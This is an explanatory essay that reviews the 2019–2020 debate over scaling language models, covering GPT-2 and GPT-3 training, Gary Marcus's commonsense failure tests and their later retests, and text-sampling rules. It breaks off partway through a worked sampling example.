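# The case against scaling up language models, as critics made it in 2019 and 2020

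## What language-model scaling was in 2019 and 2020, and who objected to it

A language model is a system that developers train to predict missing or next words in text. In February 2019 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Fifteen months later its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. Researchers call this scaling, which means using more adjustable numbers, more training text and more computation with much the same method. Some people thought scaling could plausibly lead to general intelligence. Many others publicly objected that it would stop short of reasoning or understanding, or would cost more than anyone could pay. Whether each objection was reasonable on the evidence then available is a separate question from whether it turned out to be true.

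### How a model learns to predict words

GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software first cuts text into these tokens. Given a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. It computes these probabilities from the passage and from its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The parameters start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

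During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and a program compares the predictions with the actual tokens. The program then uses calculus to find the direction to change each parameter to make the actual tokens more probable, and moves each one slightly in that direction. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, so developers can train on pages scraped from the web.

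Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, write the probability of a whole text *x* as the product of the predictions for its tokens *s*:

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The loss is the average error of those predictions. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

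$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

A lower loss is better. If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss at that position is about 0.69, and if it gave 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Papers of the period often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard test, GPT-2's perplexity was 35.8 and GPT-3's was 20.5.

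Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens processed, compute is roughly 6*ND*, so doubling both quadruples the compute.

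### GPT-2, BERT and GPT-3

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Its training text came from web pages linked by users of the forum site Reddit, limited to links that had earned at least three points from other users. After cleaning, 8 million pages remained, totaling 40 gigabytes of text.

The public noticed GPT-2's fluency, but the paper's main claim concerned tasks nobody had trained it to do. Web text contains accidental demonstrations of many tasks, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation, and Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model would learn the tasks in order to predict the text. They could get a rough summary by adding "TL;DR:" after an article. GPT-2 showed some ability at these tasks, but most of its results were poor. It scored 55 out of 100 on a reading-comprehension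 test where people score 89, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. But the smallest of the four versions they trained stayed below 1% on those questions, and even the largest was still underfitting its training text, meaning that it had not yet learned all the regularities in it. In its public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI concluded that performance should improve further with more compute and data. OpenAI held back the full model at first, over fears of misuse, and released larger versions in stages. In the meantime, critics made good use of TalktoTransformer, a public website where anyone could type a sentence and see a released version continue it.

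Most researchers in 2019, though, worked with a different design. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained a model called BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. BERT came in versions of 110 million and 340 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. This first, general stage is called pretraining. Researchers then adapted the model to a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples of that task. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Starting from the pretrained model, every result in the paper took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. BERT raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, by 7.7 points to 80.5. But each task needed its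 own labelled dataset, from about 2,500 examples to 392,000, and a model can learn the quirks of such a dataset along with the skill it is supposed to test.

GPT-3 was meant to do without that step. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's architecture almost unchanged and trained eight sizes of it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset. For the largest model, the rule of six gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and the paper's figure is 3.14 × 10²³. A machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take 3,640 days to do that much computation.

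The researchers used few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning. They put a handful of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into the model's input, followed by a new case, and let the model continue the text without changing any of its parameters. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. In 2020, some people found GPT-3's results astonishing and others found them underwhelming.

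### What supporters claimed

Supporters of scale most often cite Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which does not mention language models. Sutton, known for work on learning from reward, described a pattern that had repeated over seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the domain into a program. This helps for a while, but progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the program. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

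*The Bitter Lesson* supports larger language models by analogy, but the analogy is incomplete because Sutton's argument relies on computation getting cheaper. The hundredfold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took fifteen months, far too short a time for falling chip prices to offset the cost, so somebody had to spend more. Sutton's argument gives a reason to expect general methods to win in the long run, but not to expect that any particular next step is worth its price.

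Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, applied the claim to language in October 2019, when he told The New Yorker that a machine with enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Gwern Branwen (2020), an independent writer, gave the fullest version in *The scaling hypothesis*, an essay dated to the day the GPT-3 paper appeared and revised since. Its "strong" hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to predict all of that data.

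*The Scaling Hypothesis* bases its argument on a model's loss, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers it to about 5, learning which words exist to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to just under 3. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people doing the same task reach about 0.7. Branwen attributes the remaining gap to everything that takes thought, such as keeping track of whether a character is alive or knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt. Each such ability improves prediction only slightly (always getting "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character), so a model acquires it late, after learning the easier regularities. Branwen also argues that size should help because internet-scale text contains too many sums to store. A small network can memorise sums, but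 at some point the simplest way to predict them is to do addition.

The argument depends on two claims, that near-perfect prediction requires understanding and that practicable training can get close enough to perfect. Branwen called the first "logically impeccable" but admitted having long doubted the second, because it might require more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different architecture. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss kept falling on trend at a size where Branwen had expected it to depart from that trend. Branwen also conceded knowing of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what would happen, or who could say which abilities a further drop in loss would bring.

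### The critics, and three different claims

The critics had little in common besides their target. The best known, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, came to GPT-2 from an old dispute over how much knowledge must be built into a mind. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), Marcus treated the model as a test of John Locke's view that a mind needs little beyond learning from experience. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time, and it was trained on an enormous quantity of text. Marcus praised its fluency and its ability to stay on topic, but reported that it lost track of simple events and quantities, and concluded that the experiment had so far failed. Marcus also disagreed with Sutskever about the first of the two steps, arguing that prediction is only part of comprehension because people understand sentences they did not predict.

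Linguists, among them Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, objected on different grounds, arguing that text alone does not contain what is needed to learn meaning. Benchmark builders had a more practical complaint, because they found that fine-tuned models reached high scores by exploiting accidental patterns in the test data. Brown and colleagues accepted the point, writing that such scores "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task", and gave it as one reason to try few-shot prompting instead. Others focused mainly on how much money and electricity scaling required, and on who could still afford to take part.

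Doubts also came from managers who held the budgets at large laboratories. In a December 2019 Wired interview, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, said the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold each year. He said an experiment might cost millions of dollars at the time, but the cost would not reach hundreds of millions or billions because "nobody can afford that". Branwen, an outside observer, thought Google Brain was too tied to near-term products to bet on such expensive experiments. He thought DeepMind was committed to a "weak" scaling hypothesis, which holds that large computers matter but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.

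These people were making at least three claims, and the claims can be true or false independently of one another.

The claim that scaling will not suffice is a prediction about what larger models will be able to do. It has to specify the task, since a method may suffice for fluent prose and fail for reliable reasoning. It also has to define "scaling", because if a later model succeeds after its developers added a new kind of training, that success does not clearly refute the claim. Larger models could be very useful even if the claim is true. A later essay on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicts that people will make "wonderful new things" with bigger models, but that those models will not be smart in any way that GPT-3 is not.

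*Scaling will not be affordable* is a claim about budgets and prices. Someone can hold it while believing that a model a thousand times larger would reason perfectly well, so the relevant evidence is what companies go on to spend rather than how well their models reason.

The claim that scaling is the wrong goal is a judgement about what research is for. Critics might hold it because they believe that building a better predictor teaches scientists little about language, that the same money would do more good elsewhere, or that a field should not depend on machines only a few companies own. No test score can refute the claim, though results can make the alternatives look better or worse.

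In practice critics mixed the three objections, often within a paragraph. Pesenti said that deep learning was very far from human intelligence, then that its costs could not keep rising, and described the result as hitting "the wall", as if both were the same obstacle. Marcus moved from GPT-2's errors to the advice that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches". That advice follows only if larger models would make the same errors, which tests on GPT-2 could not establish. Supporters made the opposite mistake when they treated a falling loss as an answer to people who were asking what the loss measured.

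### The evidence at three dates

How reasonable an objection was depends heavily on the month in which someone made it. GPT-3's release did not settle the debate. Branwen, writing two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion shifted as outsiders began using it. In October 2020, researchers met to discuss such models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of that meeting, reports that participants found it remarkable that the models' abilities came merely from increasing model size and training data.

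| Date | Evidence for further gains from scale | Evidence against, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Larger versions of GPT-2 did better on most tasks, and the largest still underfitted its text. The larger BERT beat the smaller on every GLUE task reported. | Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance without task training "still far from use-able". It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's pilot test. Pesenti reported costs rising tenfold a year. |
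| Mid-2020 | Kaplan and colleagues had found a smooth fall in loss with scale, and GPT-3 extended it over a further hundredfold of compute. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error; the 13-billion-parameter version managed about half. Readers told its short news articles from human ones 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. | GPT-3 got 9–10% of five-digit sums right and did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. A software bug had left some test material in its training data. Its authors published their own list of limitations. |
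| End of 2020 | Outsiders had tried GPT-3 for themselves for some months. Several participants in the October meeting expected the trend to continue in much larger models. | As of 26 October, by Branwen's count, no other model came near GPT-3 in size and none had passed 17 billion parameters. Nobody could say in advance which abilities a given fall in loss would bring. |

At the end of 2019, the largest model of this kind that anyone had described had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. Sceptics and enthusiasts arguing about scaling that December were both extrapolating well beyond anything measured. A year later, there were measurements for much larger models, but they came from a single family of models that one company had trained and largely tested itself.

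## Failures of reasoning in GPT-2 and GPT-3

The best-known evidence against GPT-2's reasoning came from how it completed unfinished sentences that critics typed into public websites such as TalktoTransformer. Gary Marcus had been collecting its mistakes since at least October 2019, and described them in The Gradient in January 2020. Seven months later, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a similar collection of GPT-3's mistakes. People have since tried many of the same unfinished sentences on newer models, so readers can trace one objection, nearly word for word, through several generations of models.

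### Marcus's case against GPT-2

Marcus was arguing against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as well as John Locke. In 2015 Hinton had told the Guardian that Google was working on a way to encode thoughts as sequences of numbers, and that this could plausibly lead to software with common sense. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that sentences have a tree structure, which children are born expecting. GPT-2 had no such trees, and Marcus accepted that if such a system really could converse and reason, it would be "a powerful indictment of linguistics".

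Marcus's essay opens with generous praise for GPT-2's strengths. Readers often could not tell small batches of its sentences from a native speaker's. It usually kept to the characters named in a passage, coped well with typos and missing words, and could sometimes supply a fact, such as the word "eclipse" for the moon blocking the sun. Engineers had written few if any rules about subjects such as eclipses to make this possible. Marcus was struck that the model completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and gave the right language for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai too, without a database of countries and languages.

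GPT-2 made mistakes when the right continuation depended on keeping track of what had happened. One prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, then ended with "the total number is". GPT-2 continued with "five trophies". Another prompt described putting one cookie on each of four plates, and GPT-2 gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling".

GPT-2 also made mistakes about geography when Marcus tried places that the training text probably mentioned less often. In its completions, someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, someone from Hamburg spoke English, and people from Cleveland and Trenton spoke Spanish. Of the five places he tried, only Figueres, in Spain, got the expected language. Answers also changed from one run to the next. When the prompt described a man from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, GPT-2 gave the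 man's most likely language as Greek on one run, Latin on another and "Coptic Arabic" on a third. It had learned to supply the name of a language, but it was much less reliable at supplying the right one.

GPT-2 did no better at simple logic. Given the premises that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, it produced "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it produced the conclusion that A is bigger than B. This is true, since it repeats the first premise, though Marcus presents it as a failure. It is wrong only for a reader who recognises a textbook exercise and expects "A is bigger than C". On another run GPT-2 left a blank and added that this "can also become a huge hit", which does not follow from the premises.

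GPT-2's score of 20.6% came from a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Marcus (2020), a longer paper from that February, includes two typical items. In one, the speaker dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday and has yet to pick them up, and the question is where the clothes are. The score is hard to interpret because the essay gives no scores for people or smaller models. If the other items were also open questions, a model with no relevant ability would score close to zero, so 20.6% would suggest that GPT-2 had some ability but was far from dependable.

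When Marcus first posted the counting errors on Twitter in October, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed them as a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus responded with prompts that had no numbers in them. In one, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". In another, a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and GPT-2 wrote that a few drops of beer remained. LeCun's explanation does not cover these errors. It had some merit for arithmetic, because tokens split long numbers awkwardly, and users later found that GPT-3 added much better when they wrote the numbers with commas.

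### Predicting a word and working out what happened

Marcus called Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would amount to understanding "fundamentally misguided". He argued that comprehension means working out what a sentence reports, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. For example, Shakespeare's audience understood the eighteenth sonnet when it compared someone to a summer's day, though the comparison probably surprised them a little.

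The sonnet example shows that a reader can understand without predicting perfectly. Sutskever had claimed the converse, that perfect prediction requires understanding, and the example doesn't refute that. The trophy example is more relevant to his claim. Marcus wrote that predicting that some number comes next is different from inferring what has happened on the table, and this was plainly true of GPT-2. But a perfect predictor would also have to get the number right, and training does reward a model for doing that.

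Learning to count reduces a language model's average loss very little. A model that knows a digit comes next, but spreads its probability evenly over all ten, has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on that token. A model that counts the trophies in the passage and gives "three" a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11. If one token in a thousand depends on such counting, learning to count lowers the average loss by roughly 0.002. Branwen's argument that models acquire such abilities late rests on gains of this size. But training can keep pushing the model towards counting after its prose is good, and Sutskever was relying on this.

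Neither of them raised in this exchange the complication that the web is full of fiction, jokes and mistakes, which a perfect predictor of web text would also have to reproduce. For example, given the opening of a badly told story, it should continue the story badly.

Marcus thought the public had fallen for the ELIZA effect, named after a 1966 chatbot therapist that people credited with understanding even though it worked almost entirely by matching keywords. He wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA did and just had "a larger database". That is hard to reconcile with the strengths he had listed, such as linking Shanghai to Mandarin, which keyword matching could not do. His complaint about the press was better founded. The Economist had published an interview with GPT-2, and for every answer it printed there were four that were less coherent or less funny, so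 readers who saw only the chosen answers could not judge the model. The same worry about selection applies to collections of failures, and it became the main point of dispute over GPT-3.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their prompts in August 2020. Their article for MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), printed six of the failures. In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is wider than the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw. GPT-3 also had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court, and it answered an earlier question about clothes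 left at the dry cleaner's with "I have a lot of clothes."

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2, and that you could "never really trust what it says". They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit", but the hundredfold increase was in parameters. By their own figure of 450 gigabytes, the text had grown about elevenfold.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published online, gives the full results of 157 tests made from about 80 distinct prompts. Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts at "temperatures" of both 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and 0.7, where it sometimes picks a less probable one. Marcus and Davis marked 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, so GPT-3 failed outright in 45% of the tests.

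Marcus and Davis designed their prompts to be hard, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt to which the game gave a reasonable answer. They kept no record of how many they dropped. As they acknowledge, the 45% is therefore not an error rate for GPT-3 on common-sense questions. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged other researchers from using the prompts to measure progress. The magazine article does not mention the filtering, which the blogger nostalgebraist criticised.

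How much the filter matters depends on how many prompts the testers began with, which is unreported. Suppose they began with 100 and dropped 20 that AI Dungeon answered well. If GPT-3 then failed 36 of the remaining 80 (45%) and would have passed all 20 dropped prompts, its failure rate on the original 100 was 36%. If they instead began with 800 and dropped 720, all of which GPT-3 would have passed, the same 36 failures would be 4.5% of the total. The published tally is compatible with both cases.

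Two of the six failures in the article also came from prompts that GPT-3 had completed acceptably at the other temperature setting. At 0.7, its solution for getting a dining table into the living room was to take the table apart. In another prompt, someone at a party stirs lemonade with a cigarette. At zero, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. The article printed the 0.7 continuation, which changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. Readers could see both versions only by following the link to the full list.

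Marcus and Davis also tried the cranberry-juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of grape juice. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital every time, and all three counted as successes. With grape juice, the drinker died. GPT-3 therefore gave nearly the same ending for all four liquids, and was right when the liquid was harmful. This fits Marcus and Davis's explanation that, in ordinary text, phrases about someone who cannot smell a drink and swallows it anyway often come before a death. On this one story, their diagnosis of pattern-matching looks correct, and the score of three out of four overstates how well the model reasoned.

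### What a failed prompt can show

A search for failures can prove that failures exist and show what they look like. This was useful in August 2020, when OpenAI was preparing to charge companies for access to GPT-3. A single completion in which someone drinks grape juice and dies is enough to show that nobody should have used the model unsupervised for advice about what is safe to drink. But such a search cannot measure how common failures are or establish that the model lacks an ability. It also cannot show whether GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2, because nobody ran the same unfiltered questions on both.

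Gwern Branwen wrote in *GPT-3* (2020) that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence." Branwen compared testing the model to giving an IQ test to a sulking child, who could easily do badly on purpose but would be unlikely to do well by accident. For example, better prompts raised GPT-3's score above 70% on a word-sense test where OpenAI had found it no better than chance. GPT-3 also translated from French worse with ten worked examples than with only a label for each language, apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

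Wrong continuations can have ordinary causes. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and nothing in the prompts indicated that they were test questions. A story that mentions a head cold, an odd ingredient and a thirsty drinker usually ends badly, and a human writer asked to finish it might well kill the drinker. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander made the same argument about the Trenton prompt. Americans do not tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so a person from New Jersey who claims to be fluent in a language may well mean Spanish. When Alexander rewrote the prompt to ask for a Trenton native's most likely first language, a later version of GPT-3 answered English. Wrong answers can also be due to chance. If a model sampled at a temperature above zero gives the right answer 60% of the time, a single run will make it look ignorant 40% of the time.

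Marcus and Davis had anticipated the reply about wording. They reported that GPT-3 answered correctly about the grape juice if they first explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, and then offered two options, dangerous or safe. They objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. This is a good objection to relying on GPT-3, and it does not conflict with Branwen's point about what the model can do under the best conditions. The success with the new wording was also not strong evidence of knowledge, because random guessing would have produced "safe" half the time and the article reports no matching question about bleach.

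Branwen's standard also has a weakness. If the only question is "whether any prompt works", no number of failures can count against a model, and a tester can keep rewording the prompt until a lucky answer turns up. To settle the matter, a tester has to choose a prompt in advance and try it on many new questions. Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss later came closer to this in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage* (2021), where they asked GPT-3 many types of question about one fixed passage. GPT-3's accuracy varied with the type of question, which a single verdict on whether the model understands would have hidden.

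### Retests from 2022 to 2025

In 2022 Alexander tried the old prompts on what he described as an advanced version of GPT-3. It correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. He gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that GPT-3 had failed.

| Prompt, in outline | First result | Retest in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2: five | Three |
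| One cookie on each of four plates | GPT-2: 24, with toppings | Four |
| Keys left in a pub; the speaker goes home | GPT-2: on an old genie in a tower | In the speaker's purse |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out | GPT-2: drops of beer remain | A third of a litre remains |
| Grew up in Hamburg; speaks fluent … | GPT-2: English | German |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | GPT-3: the drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to see if it tastes worse |
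| Table wider than the doorway | GPT-3: saw the door in half | Take the legs off |
| Lawyer whose only clean suit is a bathing suit | GPT-3: wears it to court | Wears it, but admits it is not normal court attire |

Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic finds trivial tasks that a model fails and says they require real intelligence, a bigger model then does them, and the critic finds harder ones. He did not claim to have proved Marcus wrong. He allowed that people might have some kind of intelligence that these models lack, but argued that if so, none of Marcus's examples had identified it.

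In *What does it mean when an AI fails* (2022), Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he thought the underlying fault remained, which he described as a lack of "cognitive models of the world". On this view, larger collections of text fix individual failures, but people can still find new ones. He offered to bet that, given GPT-4, he and Davis would find lots of failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He would win even if the model got only one answer in a hundred wrong. Alexander did not take the bet, because he also expected them to find mistakes. Marcus allowed that GPT-4 might make fewer "absolute howlers", and that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. He and Alexander largely agreed about what GPT-4 would do, but disagreed about whether a falling error rate would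 ever amount to understanding.

Davis also found a serious flaw in Alexander's method. Alexander retested only the prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. If a model gets each prompt right half the time, about half of its failures will look fixed on a retest, even though the model hasn't changed. The dining table and lemonade examples had already shown this in 2020.

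In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 prompts from 2020, including ones GPT-3 had answered correctly, on the version OpenAI was then offering the public. They counted 50% successes, up from 45% in 2020, but some answers had got worse. For a prompt about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct total of seven in 2020 but gave five in 2022. Davis and Marcus still found the new version much less likely to give bizarre answers or drift onto strange tangents.

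Their rerun is fairer than Alexander's retest, but it is too small to show that little had changed. With samples of 157 and 80, the difference of five points has a standard error of about seven, so the figures are compatible with no improvement and with a gain of well over ten points. The marking was also strict. One answer about a bowl of soup with no spoon sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but it failed because it went on to suggest a fork if there were no spoons. A model that writes longer answers has more chances to fail under this rule.

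*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, had by then asked whether the improvements came from OpenAI patching failures as critics published them. It described a question that GPT-3 had earlier answered with various kinds of nonsense and now answered with the same sensible reply every time. Alexander had tried to guard against this by pairing each old prompt with a new one of the same kind, and he found no sign of patching.

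*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reported that GPT-4 correctly answered all fifteen prompts from Alexander's article. The test was easier in one respect, because GPT-4 was first instructed to complete the prompts briefly. Commenters pointed out that the prompts were by then famous and almost certainly in its training data. Others replied that most copies online came with the wrong continuations, so memorising them would not have helped, and one had reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. None of this was a controlled study, but a model that had only memorised fifteen answers should have done worse when the wording changed.

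Marcus moved on to other errors. In early 2025 he asked the free version of ChatGPT for a table of American states, and it left several out. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) reports that o1, a paid OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering, listed all fifty states when given the same request, but concedes that the model's table probably still contained some mistakes. Marcus had shown that millions of people were using a product that could not reliably list the states, but not that the best models of the time would fail at the task.

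### Reasoning and reliability since 2025

Models such as o1 made it possible to test reasoning on problems with long, checkable solutions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested this with puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023. Models that wrote out their reasoning beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but past a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped.

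Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He pointed out, correctly, that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models down for not solving them. He also objected that the longest Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. That doesn't explain the errors on the ten-disk puzzle, which needs only about 10,000 tokens, at ten or so per move, when the limit was 64,000. Finally, when Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models wrote a correct one. This shows that a model can have the method and still slip while carrying out a thousand steps one by one, as most people would. All of this concerns models from early 2025.

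Later results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the view that such systems cannot reason. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. In 2020, GPT-3 answered only about one in ten five-digit addition problems correctly. How much of this progress came from scaling and how much from new kinds of training is a separate question, but the pessimistic reading of Marcus's examples was wrong about what GPT-2's descendants would be able to do.

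The complaint that "you can never really trust what it says" has held up better. In November 2026, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, with a rate of one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the nonprofit reported comparable results on the ordinary website. Many of these errors may have nothing to do with reasoning, because a model can reason correctly and still give a deadline that changed after its training ended.

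Unreliability also matters less in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a formal proof. Developers can let a system make thousands of attempts and keep only the one that works. Someone who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline gets one answer and has to look elsewhere to check it.

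## Failures of coherence in long generated text

Marcus's prompts about trophies and lost keys tested GPT-2 on a sentence or two. The model had further faults when it wrote at length, including repetitive text and unnatural changes of topic, which OpenAI listed in its February 2019 announcement.

Some of these faults are visible even in the samples OpenAI chose to publish. In the most famous, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, a scientist names the animals after their "distinctive horn", but in the next sentence they have four horns each. In a Tolkien pastiche, Gimli, who is a dwarf, tells somebody "You are in good hands, dwarf". He is later described as having been in the thick of a battle but not having taken part in it. A victory speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy turns into an email exchange about how scientists rebuilt his brain after two paragraphs of the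 speech.

Radford and colleagues also printed unselected samples. In one, GPT-2 continued a history of Civil War soldiers with a Captain Dall, who was born in 1829, joined the Army in 1836 at age seven, and after years as a captain was promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank. Each sentence sounds like a regimental history, but the dates and ranks don't fit together.

### Samples that somebody had chosen

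OpenAI labelled each of its eight GPT-2 samples with the number of tries it had taken. Three were first attempts, but the unicorn story took ten tries and the Kennedy speech took 25. OpenAI admitted in a footnote to "some meta-cherry-picking", since it had also chosen which samples to show. It estimated that GPT-2 produced a reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

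The Economist's interview with GPT-2, which Marcus had criticised for its selection, gave readers less information about its method. Its author, Tom Standage, explained the method in a separate post on Medium, which the news site Mind Matters (2020) quoted in an article calling the interview dishonest. Standage had found that questions alone did not produce very relevant answers, so he picked the best of five responses each time. If GPT-2 gave a usable answer one time in five, an editor with five to choose from would have at least one usable answer for about 67% of the questions. Choosing also makes the answers more consistent, because the editor can drop any that contradict an earlier one.

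### How software chooses the next word

A language model only supplies probabilities for the next token. A separate rule chooses one token, and the software adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a bad choice becomes part of the input for every later prediction.

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable token, like the zero temperature setting in Marcus and Davis's tests. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Plain sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Top-*k* sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. OpenAI used it for its published samples, with *k* set to 40.

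Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed a rule called nucleus sampling. The nucleus is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least *p*, a threshold that the user picks in advance:

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid \text{text so far}) \ge p$$

Here *V*⁽ᵖ⁾ is the nucleus. The software discards every token outside it, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and samples from them.

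Suppose a model with a vocabulary of five words has to continue "The old captain walked down to the". The table gives the chance that each rule picks each word.

| Next word | Model's probability, and plain sampling | Greedy | Top-*k*, *k* = 2 | Nucleus, *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 40% | 100% | 62.5% | 50% |
| beach | 24% | 0 | 37.5% | 30% |
| boat | 16% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| cellar | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
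| Tuesday | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

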